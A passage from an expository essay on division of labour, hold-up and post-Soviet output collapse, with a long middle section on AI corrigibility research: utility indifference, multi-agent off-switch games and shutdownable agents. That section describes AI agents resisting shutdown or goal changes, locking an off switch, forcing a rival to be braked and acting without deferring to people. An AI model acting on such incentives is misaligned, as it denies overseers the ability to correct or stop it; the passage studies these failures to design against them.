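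Two numbers between 0 and 1 determine the result. The first, α, measures how easily one task can replace another, with an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − α). The other, β, measures how fast revenue rises with output. The workers together receive a share β/(α + β) of the revenue. A worker who makes slightly more of the effort that the contract leaves open gains only a fraction α/(α + β) of what this adds to revenue. With β = 0.5:

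| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Workers' joint share of revenue | Share of the value of extra effort that goes to the worker who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 62% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 71% | 29% |

When tasks are more complementary, workers receive more in total, but their pay comes mainly from the harm they could do by withholding their work and depends less on how good that work is. So they put in less effort, specialising becomes less profitable, and the firm chooses fewer roles. Acemoglu and colleagues show that incomplete contracts do more damage where tasks are more complementary, which is also where a group loses the most when one agent stops.

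They explain employment differently from Marglin, who argued that employers divide the work to take more from workers. In a version of their model in which workers can't pay the firm up front, the firm keeps more of the revenue if it becomes an employer instead of hiring outside contractors, so it divides the work further. The model assumes an elasticity of substitution above 1, so it doesn't cover perfect complements such as P and Q.

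### The fall in output after central planning

Hold-up could in principle stop production altogether. In *Disorganization* (1997), Blanchard and Kremer argued that something like this happened in the former Soviet Union. In ten of the fifteen countries, official output in 1996 was less than half its 1989 level. Some activity had moved off the books, but one study that allowed for this still found a fall of 35% between 1989 and 1994. Under central planning, a firm often had or knew of only one supplier for an input, and the planner could force that supplier to deliver. When central planning ended, the firms had to bargain.

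In their simplest model, a good passes through a chain of firms and is worth nothing until the last one has finished it. No firm can commit to a price in advance, so each buys its input, does its work and only then bargains with the next firm. If the finished good sells for 1 and each bargain splits the value equally, the firm that supplies the last one gets 1/2, the firm before it gets half of that, and so on. With five bargains, the first firm to process the raw material expects to receive 1/32, so it can't offer the supplier of the material more than that. If the supplier can sell the material elsewhere for 0.04, it does so and the whole chain stops, although all the firms would be better off making the finished good and sharing its full value.

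Private information can have a similar effect even without a chain. Suppose a firm needs inputs from four suppliers, each of whom has a secret alternative worth anything between 0 and 1. With all four inputs, the firm makes goods worth 4. It profits most by offering each supplier 0.8. At that price, all four accept only 41% of the time, and total output, including what the suppliers produce elsewhere, averages three-quarters of what it would be if they always delivered.

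In their third model, the fear that others will leave is enough to make output collapse. A firm's key workers produce 1 each if they all stay, but if any of them leaves, output per worker falls to 0.2 because the replacements are worse. Each has a private alternative worth up to 1.01 and must decide whether to stay before knowing what the others will do. The firm makes an average of 0.92 per worker with two key workers, but only 0.21 with three. If workers could see the others' choices before deciding, it would make 0.97. When no alternative is worth more than 1, a firm with enough cash can prevent the collapse by promising everyone the full wage whatever happens, but most former state firms had little cash.

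Blanchard and Kremer tested the prediction that output should have fallen most for goods with many different inputs. They gathered figures, mostly for 1992 to 1994, on 159 goods in Russia, six other former Soviet republics, Albania and Macedonia. Output of the average good fell by 46%. They measured complexity by how evenly an industry's spending was spread over different inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, where cotton products scored 0.19 and medical equipment 0.94. A good one standard deviation more complex than average lost roughly a further 3% to 8% of its output, depending on which other factors they controlled for.

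That supports the theory, but the effect is small beside a fall of 46%. The measure of complexity is also crude. It ranks logging above railway equipment, and it counts an industry's inputs without showing how many came from a supplier that was hard to replace. Such errors would tend to hide an effect. But complex goods are often durable, and people put off buying durable goods in any recession, which could make the effect look larger than it is. Allowing for durability reduced the estimate, and an imperfect measure of durability may have left some of this bias in place.

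Surveys of firms give more direct evidence. The table shows the percentage of Russian industrial firms that said each problem limited their production.

| Year | Shortage of materials | Insufficient demand | Shortage of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 82 | 4 | 18 |
| 1992 | 46 | 51 | 45 |
| 1993 | 23 | 41 | 62 |
| 1995 | 22 | 47 | 64 |

From 1992 onwards, no more than 11% of firms reported shortages of materials in Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, where suppliers were less specialised and Western firms were closer. In Kyrgyzstan in 1993, between 26% and 63% of firms, depending on the industry, named shortages as their main problem. Industries that bought more of their materials abroad didn't report more shortages, so the collapse of trade between the former Soviet republics probably wasn't the main cause.

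Several other explanations fit some of these facts. Firms may have been reorganising and not yet seen the benefits, or wages may have been too rigid for workers to move to new jobs, but neither would naturally produce shortages. Controlled prices would, and they probably explain much of the 82% reporting shortages in 1991, since Russia freed most prices only in January 1992. But a fifth of firms still reported shortages three years later. By then, far more firms complained of weak demand or a lack of money, which suggests that broken supply chains were only part of the problem in Russia.

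Monopoly is another possible explanation for the fall in output. Ickes (2003), in *Lecture Note on Disorganization*, doubts that firms simply cut output to raise prices, because stocks of unsold goods were growing. A better version of the explanation uses the supply chains that Blanchard and Kremer describe. If each monopolist in a chain adds its own mark-up, the final price rises with the number of stages, so output would also fall most for goods with long chains. Comparing complex and simple goods therefore can't distinguish this explanation from hold-up.

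Marin and Schnitzer, in *Disorganization and Financial Collapse*, reproduced Blanchard and Kremer's result with data on 165 barter deals in Ukraine in 1997. They found that money shortages and barter also had important effects on output growth. In their account, barter helped firms trade when nobody could enforce a debt, because the goods served as a hostage.

Blanchard and Kremer attribute the rise in China's output during its reforms partly to simpler production in many small factories and partly to a government that could still enforce deliveries. This fits their theory, but China differed from the Soviet Union in so many other ways that this comparison alone can't show whether the theory is correct.

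### Dependence as discipline

Specialised firms and teams can last even though agents who depend on each other can do so much harm. One explanation is that an agent who exploits its partners also depends on them, and risks losing their cooperation.

Suppose the P-maker could get an extra 11.5 coins from the Q-maker, half of the Q-maker's usual 23, by withholding parts on a day when a customer is waiting. The Q-maker would then refuse to work with it again. If the P-maker can make the whole product alone, it would earn 22 coins a day instead of 23, so withholding parts pays unless it expects to work with the Q-maker for at least 11.5 more days. If it can make only P, it has more reason to cooperate, because it would lose all 23 coins a day, and half a day's expected future work is enough to deter it.

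This argument also assumes the Q-maker will carry out its threat. A Q-maker that can work alone loses only one coin a day by refusing, so the threat is believable. One that can't make P loses everything it earns, and will probably take the P-maker back. The threat therefore deters cheating best when the agent tempted to cheat has no fallback but its partner does. When neither has a fallback, each may behave badly, expecting the other to give in.

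The threat works only while the agents expect to need each other in future. If both know they will part after 30 days, the P-maker has nothing to lose by exploiting the Q-maker on the last day. The Q-maker expects this and won't cooperate that day anyway, so it can't punish exploitation on day 29 by refusing to cooperate on day 30. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day. An uncertain end is less damaging, provided there is always a good enough chance of another day. Blanchard and Kremer think shorter horizons help explain why Soviet firms took the plan less seriously once reform seemed likely in the mid-1980s. They also cite an account of nineteenth-century whalers, whose norms of cooperation began to break down as their industry collapsed.

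A good outside option has the same effect as a short horizon. If the P-maker can earn 23 coins a day elsewhere, the P-maker loses nothing if its partner refuses to deal with it, no matter how long they would otherwise have worked together. New opportunities can therefore weaken cooperation in a group even if no member takes them.

An agent's dependence on the others may not deter it from passing on faulty parts, because it keeps its share until someone traces them. Dependence also can't prevent poor work by an agent that has become less skilled, however much that agent stands to lose.

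Partners can still discipline an agent whose goal has changed, as long as it values something they can withhold. If the P-maker now wants money for some other purpose, it still needs its 23 coins a day and may be as reliable as ever. But if all it wants is a large pile of P, and it has enough material to keep making more, the Q-maker has nothing to threaten it with.

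## Agents designed not to mind a partner's change of goal

When the Q-maker can't discipline the P-maker, the people who run the pair may still be able to change the P-maker's goal or switch it off. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives three reasons why a developer might want to change an AI agent's goal: the developer specified the wrong goal, the agent learned a different goal from the intended one, or the developer changed their mind. Hudson treats switching an agent off as a special case, in which the new goal is to shut down immediately.

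An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist having that goal changed, because it is less likely to reach the goal once it stops pursuing it. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off despite that reason. In a group, an agent may accept changes to itself but still have a reason to prevent changes to a partner it depends on.

### What a partner's continuation is worth

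Suppose both agents in the two-part example care about the pair's total output, and neither can take over the other's role. If the operators switch one agent off at the start of the day, the specialists lose 46 products and the independent pair loses 22, so specialising roughly doubles what the remaining agent loses when its partner is stopped. If the chance of a stop is 10%, a specialist can expect to save 4.6 products by preventing it, and an independent agent 2.2.

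A specialist wouldn't spend twice as long as an independent agent on prevention, though. The specialised pair loses a product for every five minutes a specialist spends away from its work, while an independent agent loses one in about ten minutes. The specialist would spend at most 23 minutes to remove the 10% risk, and the independent agent at most 22. The specialist's larger stake matters most when interfering takes no working time, for example when an agent only has to keep quiet about its partner's faulty behaviour.

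If each agent instead cares only about its own earnings, an independent agent loses nothing when its partner stops, while a specialist who receives half the proceeds loses 23 coins. In that case, the entire loss comes from the division into roles.

### Compensating an agent for a change

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a way to remove this motive for a single agent. When the agent's reward function changes from R to R′, it receives a one-off correction equal to the reward it would have expected from then on under R minus the reward it now expects under R′. Its total expected reward is then the same with or without the change, so the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing the change.

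One example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to people wearing them. If one reward covers both jobs, the robot does best by giving everybody a wristband, which earns it 0.99 per visitor on average, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to visitors who look old enough. A correction between the two jobs cancels what the robot would gain from the extra drinks, so it goes back to judging visitors by their age. The designer wants the robot to ignore its later goal while it does the first job.

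Compensating each agent for changes to its own goal isn't enough when there are several agents. *Indifference: multiple changes, multiple agents* (Stuart Armstrong, 2019) presents a formalism that Armstrong developed with Henrik Åslund. It gives the example of two self-driving cars that train on an icy track for a race in the tropics. When a car skids, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it for the lost reward, so that it doesn't learn to avoid ice, a bad habit for the tropical race. One car then learns to force the other onto the ice. The braked car has no reason to resist because it is compensated, and its rival is now certain to win.

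### The formalism for several agents

Armstrong starts with a set of switches, visible to every agent, that determine all the agents' goals. Each setting b of the switches gives a list of reward functions r(b), one for each agent. For any such list R, π*(R) is a list of policies, or rules for choosing actions, in which each agent's policy is optimal for its own reward function. The designer has to choose a definition of "optimal", such as a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

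At turn t, after a history h of observations and actions, indifferent agents follow π*(r(bₜ)). In other words, each acts optimally for the goals that everybody has now. To give them a reason to do so, agent i receives the correction

Cᵢ = E[r(bₜ₋₁)ᵢ | h, π*(r(bₜ₋₁))] − E[r(bₜ)ᵢ | h, π*(r(bₜ))].

The first term is the future reward agent i could have expected if everyone had kept the goals of the previous turn. The second is the future reward it expects given everyone's current goals. Both terms depend on the behaviour of all the agents, so a change in one agent's goal produces a correction for the others too. If the car forced onto the ice had a 60% chance of winning, its expected reward falls from 0.6 to 0 and it receives 0.6 as a correction. Its rival's expected reward rises from 0.4 to 1 and the correction takes away 0.6, so neither car gains from the braking.

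The formalism covers repeated changes by giving the agents a correction on every turn when the switches change. The proof works backwards from the last turn. No future remains to correct for then, so each agent acts for its current goal. One turn earlier, the correction gives the future the value it would have had under that turn's goals, so the agents again act for those goals. The same argument applies to every earlier turn. Each agent's expected reward is what it would be if the goals were never to change again.

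The race is Armstrong's only example, and he does not discuss production, roles or batches, but the formalism is easy to apply to the two specialists. In this example, each agent gets one point per finished product. At minute 120 the pair has made 22 products and expects to make 24 more. If the operators switch off the P-maker, the pair expects to make no more, so each agent receives 24 points in compensation. If they switch it on again at minute 180, it spends ten minutes setting up and can then make ten more P. The expected number of further products rises from zero to ten, so each agent loses ten points. The day ends with 32 products and 14 points of compensation for each agent. Each agent's total is therefore 46 points, the same as on an undisturbed day.

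The compensation exists only in the agents' rewards, so the customers still get 14 fewer products than planned. Indifference can remove a specialist's motive to protect its partner, but it doesn't make the pair less fragile.

### What the compensation depends on

The corrections balance only if the estimates used to calculate them are right. If the Q-maker could raise the number of planned products used in the calculation from 46 to 60, it would get 14 more points from a stop at the start than from an ordinary day. Hudson mentions a similar flaw in an older indifference proposal, which gives an agent a reason to manipulate its beliefs so that it expects a high reward just before shutdown.

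A calculation made honestly can still be wrong, because there may be more than one equilibrium. When both agents make whole products, neither can raise output by changing its plan alone, although they would make two more products if they specialised together. If the calculation assumes specialised production but the agents are working independently, each gains two points when the operators stop the other.

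In a comment on Armstrong's post, David Manheim noted that the formalism seems to assume a unique optimum, and that designers must know a lot about every agent to calculate the corrections. An agent that joins later could therefore upset the balance for the rest.

### Why indifferent agents don't prepare

Suppose a plan is worth V points if nothing changes. With full compensation it is also worth V points if a change comes, so at any probability p its expected value is

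(1 − p)V + pV = V.

An indifferent agent therefore ranks plans as though its partner's goal will not change. It prefers the specialised plan (46 points) to the independent plan (44 points) at every value of p. An agent that maximised average output would stop specialising once p exceeded 1/12.

| Chance that the operators stop one agent at the start | Average output, specialised | Average output, independent | Products that indifferent agents give up |
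|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43.7 | 42.9 | 0 |
| 10% | 41.4 | 41.8 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 36.8 | 39.6 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 23.0 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
| 100% | 0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |

Even if the operators have announced that they will switch off the P-maker first thing in the morning, the indifferent pair still specialises and makes nothing. The same problem arises when agents choose batch sizes. Independent agents who work in two batches instead of one make four fewer products on a normal day but seven more if one agent stops at minute 120. Two batches give a higher average if the chance of such a stop is above 36%, but indifferent agents always choose the single long batch.

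The agents do prepare for failures that bring no compensation, such as a power cut. Suppose a breakdown stops one agent on 5% of days and the operators stop one on another 10%. The total of 15% is well above the threshold, but the agents consider only the breakdowns, so they specialise. A designer therefore can't tell from an agent's sensible precautions against breakdowns whether it will take any against being switched off.

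A taxi driver with the same kind of contract would behave the same way. Suppose the airport is 30 minutes away by motorway and 31 minutes by an ordinary road that passes the hospital. There is an even chance that after ten minutes the passenger will ask to go to the hospital instead. By then the hospital is five minutes away by the ordinary road but 45 by the motorway, because the driver can't turn round. The ordinary road takes 23 minutes on average and the motorway 42.5. A driver whose contract compensates him for any change of destination has no reason to ignore the request, but he still takes the motorway because it is one minute faster to the airport.

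Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a related result for an agent that receives a fixed reward whenever some event outside its control happens. The agent acts as though the event were impossible. For example, if its reward is fixed whenever a coin lands heads, it will bet on tails at any odds, because the bet affects its reward only when the coin lands tails.

### Giving some weight to output after a change

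One possible repair is to compensate the agents for only a share k of the points they lose. The specialised plan is then worth 46 − 46(1 − k)p and the independent plan 44 − 22(1 − k)p.

| Share of the loss compensated | Specialist's stake in preventing a stop | The agents specialise if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 8% |
| 50% | 23 | 17% |
| 80% | 9.2 | 42% |
| 90% | 4.6 | 83% |
| All | 0 | Any value |

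Partial compensation therefore brings back both preparation and the motive to interfere. The agents will change plans at the point that maximises output only if the designer removes the compensation entirely.

A better approach is for the designer to fix in advance the weight w that an agent gives to a change, regardless of how likely the change is. The agent then maximises (1 − w) times the output without a change plus w times the output with one. With w at 10%, it chooses the independent plan, which scores 41.8 against 41.4. Disabling the switch doesn't improve its score, because w stays at 10% however unlikely a stop becomes. If w instead followed the agent's estimate of that likelihood, the agent would again have a reason to disable the switch.

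The post *Corrigibility thoughts I* argues that an agent must give at least a little weight to every goal it might later receive. In its example, an agent makes paperclips but will almost certainly have to make staples later. It can choose an option that yields 100 paperclips and does no harm to staples, or one that yields 101 paperclips but has a value of minus a million for staples. An indifferent agent chooses the second for one extra paperclip. A weight of just over one in a million on staples prevents this. In the two-agent example, the agents give up specialising only when the weight is above 1/12, so a weight large enough to prevent a catastrophe can still leave them unprepared for ordinary losses.

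Rewarding flexibility in general would not be enough, because an agent that simply liked having choices might take a bad option. The same post includes one that leaves the agent free to choose between very different outcomes, but its value for staples is either minus a million or minus 999,000.

A fixed weight can still leave the agent a reason to interfere if it can change when the stop comes. Suppose the Q-maker can spend five minutes locking the switch, and the operators need until minute 120 to break the lock. With w at 10%, leaving the switch alone scores 0.9 × 46 + 0.1 × 0 = 41.4. Locking it scores 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 22 = 42.7, so the Q-maker locks it. The designer can prevent this by fixing a separate weight for each possible stopping time, since delaying the stop then doesn't change the weights.

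In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to an agent's own shutdown. They propose training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that an agent doesn't prefer to run for longer. Hudson objects to a recent version, in which agents decide as though they can't affect how long they will go on acting. He argues that their choices can then depend heavily on what would happen in very unlikely cases, which may lower performance or make them incorrigible after all. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) had already proved that agents who meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent their own shutdown, even when this means giving up other things they value.

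The weight also has to refer to an event the agents can't influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest using what would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy. In the example, this could be whether the operators would have stopped the P-maker if the Q-maker had simply done its job. But the reward then depends on a hypothetical stop rather than on what the operators do, which doesn't suit people who want the switch to control the agent. For the concert robot, Armstrong and O'Rourke instead suggest counting only drinks served to randomly picked visitors whose age a person has checked. Handing out more wristbands can't change who is picked or how old they are.

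Small adjustments to the correction can also reverse the incentive. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a fully compensated agent would lose nothing by deleting the correction. To make the agent value the correction slightly, they suggest subtracting only a share 1 − ε of the expected reward under the new goal. In their design the change comes at a fixed time. If the agents can affect whether it comes, an independent agent with ε = 1% expects 44.22 points when its partner stops and 44 when it doesn't, so it has a small reason to make its partner stop.

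### Rewarding preparation directly

A designer who knows how each plan performs after a change can choose the plan for the agents. Alternatively, the designer can add more than two points to the value of the independent plan, whether or not a change comes. This bonus depends only on how the agents organise their work, so it gives them no reason to interfere. However, the designer has to know in advance which preparations are worth rewarding, and may overlook many of the small choices an agent makes.

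Hudson's own design needs a similar addition, a small bonus for accepting changes to the agent's goal. The design lets the agent reject any change without losing reward, and scores each action by the reward the agent would expect if it did reject changes. Giving up reward to disable the switch would therefore only lower the agent's score, and the bonus makes accepting a change slightly better than rejecting it. In a simple simulated grid, agents trained this way usually accepted legitimate shutdown signals and disabled only illegitimate ones, while agents trained by the methods Hudson used for comparison almost never did both.

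But the score ignores what happens after a change, so such an agent would also prefer 46 products to 44 at any p. Hudson says that any requirement that shutdown be harmless has to be part of the original goal. The design also covers any new agents the first one creates, by letting it reject changes to them as well. A Q-maker did not create its P-maker, so without a further extension it would still have a motive to protect the P-maker.

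### Agents who defer to a person

An agent may also accept being switched off because the person at the switch knows something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models an agent that is unsure whether an action will do good or harm. It can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to allow or stop the action. If the person is likely to stop harmful actions and allow good ones, the agent does best to wait. Unlike an indifferent agent, it has a reason to keep the switch working.

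*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the game to two agents in some special cases. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines more generally whether agents that defer when alone also defer in a group. In its main model, an agent's belief about the value of its action is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the person's decisions are. A lone agent defers if μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). With σ and β both 1, that range is −0.5 to 0.5. Above the range, the agent is confident enough to act without asking, and below it, the agent switches itself off.

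The example is a firm with one marketing manager and two advertising campaigns, each run by a different agent. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone, and the other agent's campaign to be worth −0.48 if that one runs alone. If both run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 between them. The table shows what the first agent expects.

| First agent's choice | Second agent acts | Second agent waits | Second agent is off |
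|---|---|---|---|
| Act | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Switch off | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the second agent is off, the first prefers to wait. If the second acts or waits, the first prefers to act, because waiting lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The second agent reasons in much the same way about the first. In the only equilibrium where neither chooses at random, both act without asking, although each would wait if it were alone.

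An earlier version of the paper has a simpler example, in which two countries' AI systems respond to a cyber crisis. Each system gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. A system prefers to wait only if it thinks the chance of the other waiting is above one in three, so mistrust alone can make both act.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that agents who defer alone also defer together if the value of their joint action is the sum of the separate values. Adding even a constant to that sum can stop them from deferring together. With σ and β at 1, an agent whose own action has a mean value of 0.4 waits when alone. If acting together adds 0.15, its contribution when the other agent acts has a mean of 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5, so it acts. The model is theoretical and assumes that the agents choose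 simultaneously and can't communicate. Communication or turn-taking might help them agree to wait, or might give them new ways to mislead each other.

When tasks are perfectly complementary, neither agent's action is worth anything alone. Agrawal and colleagues state in a footnote that agents who defer individually will also defer together on such tasks, but that doesn't seem to follow from their definitions. An agent whose part is worthless without the other's always meets the condition for deferring individually, because waiting, acting and switching off are all worth zero. Once its partner has decided to act, the agent's contribution is worth as much as the whole product. If it believes that value has a mean of 0.8, again with σ and β at 1, it prefers to act without asking. The claim holds only if the agents are also uncertain enough about the value of the joint product.

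One proposed remedy is to design systems in which the values agents produce separately add up to roughly the value they produce together. Independent production meets this condition. Two agents who each make 22 products alone make 44 together, so testing each agent alone can show whether the pair will defer. Two specialists make nothing separately and 46 together, so they have to be tested as a pair.

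## Ways to keep some independence

Two specialists who make 46 products together but none alone are an extreme case. Agents can divide the work and still keep some ability to produce when a partner fails.

Specialists with fallback ability can still do another agent's role, perhaps more slowly. A reserve stock is made up of parts the agents made earlier and set aside. A duplicate is another agent who can do the same role. Smaller batches leave less of a missing agent's work in unfinished stock, but they don't replace the agent.

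The table gives the number of products in the two-part example when one agent stops for the rest of the day and the other notices at once.

| How the pair works | No stop | Stop at the start | Stop at minute 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised, no protection | 46 | 0 | 22 |
| Specialised, full fallback ability | 46 | 22 | 33 |
| Specialised, unfamiliar parts take 10 minutes | 46 | 14 | 29 |
| Specialised, reserve of 24 P and 24 Q | 46 | 24 | 46 |
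| Independent, one batch of 22 | 44 | 22 | 22 |
| Independent, batches of 11 then 9 | 40 | 20 | 29 |

### Fallback ability

Suppose the Q-maker stops at minute 120, when the pair has finished 22 products. The P-maker spends 55 minutes making 11 more P, ten minutes setting up for Q and the last 55 minutes making 11 Q, which brings the pair's total to 33 products. If the P-maker stops at minute 120 instead, and each Q has to fit a finished P, the Q-maker needs two set-ups and the total is 32. If the Q-maker stops at the start, the P-maker works exactly as an independent agent would and makes 22 products.

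An independent pair also makes 22 products if one agent stops at the start. Specialising therefore loses no output in that case, and it yields two more products on a normal day. Specialists with full fallback ability finish at least as many products as any independent pair, whenever the stop comes. If the stop is equally likely at every minute, they average 32.6 products, against about 27 for the best independent plans. In this example, higher output comes with greater fragility only if specialists lose the other skill or notice a failure late.

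If the survivor has half lost its second skill and takes ten minutes to make each unfamiliar part, it makes 14 products after its partner stops at the start. That is eight fewer than an independent pair would make, so specialising gives the higher average if p, the chance of such a stop, is below 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. With no second skill, the threshold was 8%. Even a poor second skill is worth having, because going from none to half speed saves 14 products, while going from half to full speed saves only eight more.

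How much output the pair loses by keeping the skill depends on when the agents practise. If they swap roles at midday, each needs one more set-up and the pair makes 44 products, which cancels the whole gain from specialising. If they swap overnight, they need no extra set-ups, because each agent sets up every morning anyway, but they learn more slowly. While permanent specialists have already reached four minutes a part and rotating agents still take five, rotation reduces the pair's output by 11 products a day.

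If the Q-maker stops at the start, the P-maker needs 22 P before it should switch to Q, and it doesn't have them until minute 120. Not knowing about the failure until then doesn't reduce output, provided that the P-maker has somewhere to put the loose parts. After that, every five minutes of delay reduces output by one product, so if it finds out at minute 180, the pair makes only ten.

### Reserve stock

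A reserve of 24 P fully covers a stop by the P-maker at minute 120, since the P-maker has already made the other 22. It doesn't help if the Q-maker stops, so the pair needs a reserve for each role, and a product with ten roles needs ten reserves. The pair can build both reserves in a day by setting aside 24 P and 24 Q and delivering 22 products instead of 46, or each agent can work two hours of overtime.

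After the P-maker stops, somebody has to spend another two hours replacing the reserve parts the pair used. The reserve lets the pair make up the shortfall on a day when nobody is waiting, which is what a group with a deadline needs, but it doesn't recover the lost working time. Fallback ability recovers some of that time, because the survivor makes missing parts instead of 24 that nobody can use.

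Spare P and fallback ability each reduce the value of the other. When the P-maker stops at minute 120, 12 spare P raise output from 22 products to 34 if the Q-maker has no fallback ability. If the Q-maker has full fallback ability, they raise output only from 33 to 39, because it would otherwise have made some of the missing P itself.

In a large network, though, flexibility may not work without stocks. *Adapting to Disruptions* (2023) simulated shortages in a network that distributes the painkiller oxycodone, and varied the distributors' flexibility from none to complete. Flexibility helped little when buyers could accept a deficit of only 5%, because new supplies had to arrive within 20 days, too soon for flexibility to make much difference. It also helped little when they could accept 10%, because by then ordinary demand had emptied the stocks.

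### Duplicates and smaller batches

Keeping a third agent idle until another fails gives up the 22 products a day it could make alone. Two specialists and a separate independent agent make 68 products on a normal day and 22 if one specialist stops at the start. With the third agent on standby, the group makes 46 in either case. Standby gives a higher average only if such stops happen on more than 48% of days.

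It is much better for the third agent to make whole products and drop that work when a role falls vacant. The group then makes 68 products on a normal day and 46 after a stop at the start. (None of this helps if the duplicate fails for the same reason as the original, as two agents that run on the same AI model may.)

Larger groups already have duplicates if several agents share each role. Ten P-makers and ten Q-makers make 460 products a day, and with one P-maker absent they make 414, a loss of 10%. If one Q-maker can switch to P halfway through the day, they make 436 and lose about 5%. Twenty independent agents also lose 5% when one is absent, but they make only 418. A P-maker who can make Q protects equally well against a Q-maker's absence, so two versatile agents out of 20 are enough to protect against any one absence.

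With ten-minute set-ups, smaller batches are poor protection, because an independent pair makes four fewer products on a normal day and gains almost nothing if an agent stops at a random minute. With one-minute set-ups, smaller batches don't reduce normal output, because each agent can make 23 products a day either in one batch or in five (three of five products and two of four). If one agent stops at minute 120, the pair finishes 23 products with one batch each and 33 with five batches each.

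### One loop instead of total flexibility

If every agent has a different role, no other agent can take over when one fails. Ten agents could each learn all ten roles, but that would require 90 extra skills. In *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility* (1991, published in 1995), Jordan and Graves showed that 10 extra skills can do almost as well if they link the agents in the right pattern.

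The agents in this case were car plants. A carmaker has to decide one to three years ahead which models each plant will be able to build, and its sales forecasts at that stage were typically off by about 40%. A plant that can build only one model stands partly idle when that model sells badly, while another plant cannot meet demand.

Jordan and Graves simulated ten plants and ten products. Each plant could make 100 units. Demand for each product averaged 100 units with a standard deviation of 40, stayed between 20 and 180, and was unrelated to demand for the others. In their terms, a link is a plant's ability to make a particular product, and a chain is a group of plants and products connected by links.

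| Which products each plant can make | Links | Average sales | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each | 10 | 853 | 0% |
| Two each, in five separate pairs of plants | 20 | 896 | 43% |
| Two each, except one plant, in an open chain | 19 | 929 | 75% |
| Two each, in one closed loop | 20 | 950 | 96% |
| All ten | 100 | 954 | 100% |

In the loop, plant 1 makes products A and J, plant 2 makes B and A, plant 3 makes C and B, and so on round to plant 10. Suppose customers want 130 of product A and only 70 of G. Plant 2 makes 30 A and cuts its production of B to 70. Plant 3 makes the missing 30 B and cuts its production of C, and each plant in turn does the same until plant 7 makes the missing 30 F in the time it no longer needs for G. No plant makes more than two products, yet plant 7's spare capacity has in effect moved to product A. If the plants were grouped into five separate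 pairs instead, that capacity could be used only within plant 7's pair.

A formula in their appendix shows why long chains help. If total capacity equals expected demand and each chain shares its capacity freely among its own products, average lost sales are about

0.4 × σ × √(mK),

where m is the number of products, σ the standard deviation of demand for each, and K the number of chains. With ten products and a σ of 40, this gives about 160 lost units for ten chains, 113 for five and 51 for one. The simulated losses were slightly smaller, partly because extreme demand was impossible. Lost sales fall because high demand for one product tends to cancel low demand for another, and a longer chain has more products to cancel out. Total flexibility adds little because one loop already connects everything. If all products sell well or badly together, there is nothing to cancel, and longer chains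 help much less.

Jordan and Graves also tested the idea on data for 16 General Motors vehicles, which they had altered to protect confidentiality. Total flexibility would have raised expected sales by 9.1% but required 110 more links. Six well-chosen links gave 94% of that increase. Several other sets of six did about as well, so a planner can choose a cheap one. A plant that builds trucks and vans can belong to the same chain as one that builds vans and cars, without either having to build both trucks and cars.

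### A loop of specialists

The loop also works for specialists, who make parts of the same product rather than separate products as the car plants did. Suppose a product needs ten different parts, which can be made in any order, and each of ten agents makes a different one under the usual times. On a normal day they finish 46 products. The table shows how many they finish when one agent is absent all day.

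| Second skills | Extra skills | Products with one agent absent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Five pairs, each agent knows its partner's role | 10 | 22 |
| One loop, each agent knows the next agent's role | 10 | 39 |
| Every agent knows every role | 90 | 39 |

In a pair, the absent agent's partner must do two full roles alone, which limits everybody else to 22 products. In the loop, the agent who knows the vacant role spends most of the day on it, the agent before them takes over most of their usual work, and so on around the loop. The nine remaining agents, with two set-ups each, can make 396 parts, enough for 39 of each kind. No arrangement of nine agents could make 40 of each.

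The loop is weaker against two absences. If two neighbours are away, a role may have nobody who can do it, and the group makes nothing. When two agents are absent at random, this happens 22% of the time. Otherwise the group makes between 22 and 35 products, depending on how far apart the absent agents are.

### What disruptions do to a chain

Jordan and Graves varied demand but assumed that every plant kept working. *Analysis of process flexibility designs under disruptions* (Mehmanchi, Bidkhori and Prokopyev, 2020) examines the same ten plants under the worst case for both demand and breakdowns. The worst case for demand is 20 units of each product, 200 in all. If two plants also fail, total flexibility still delivers 200, the loop delivers 180 and the five pairs deliver 160. The loop falls 20 short because two neighbouring failures leave one product without a plant, and the pairs fall 40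 short because losing both plants in a pair leaves two products without one.

A plant can also keep running but lose the ability to make one of its products, for example because a machine breaks. If two of these links between plant and product fail, the loop and the pairs both deliver 180 at worst. Mehmanchi and colleagues proved that when each plant makes two products, one broken link cancels the loop's worst-case advantage. Where broken links are the main danger, a firm may as well use short chains of similar products, which are usually cheaper to set up.

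They also measured fragility as the fall from the worst case without breakdowns to the worst case with them. By this measure, short chains are never more fragile than the loop when links fail, because they may have a lower worst case without breakdowns and the same worst case with them. Someone who chose by fragility alone could therefore reject the loop without gaining any extra units.

Chen, Chou and Sun (2025), in *Process Flexibility*, considered large systems in which each plant fails completely with probability ε. They calculated the smallest share of total flexibility's sales that a loop can achieve when only a few facts about demand are known. If capacity equals expected demand, this share is

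1 − d² / (4(ε + (1 − ε)d)),

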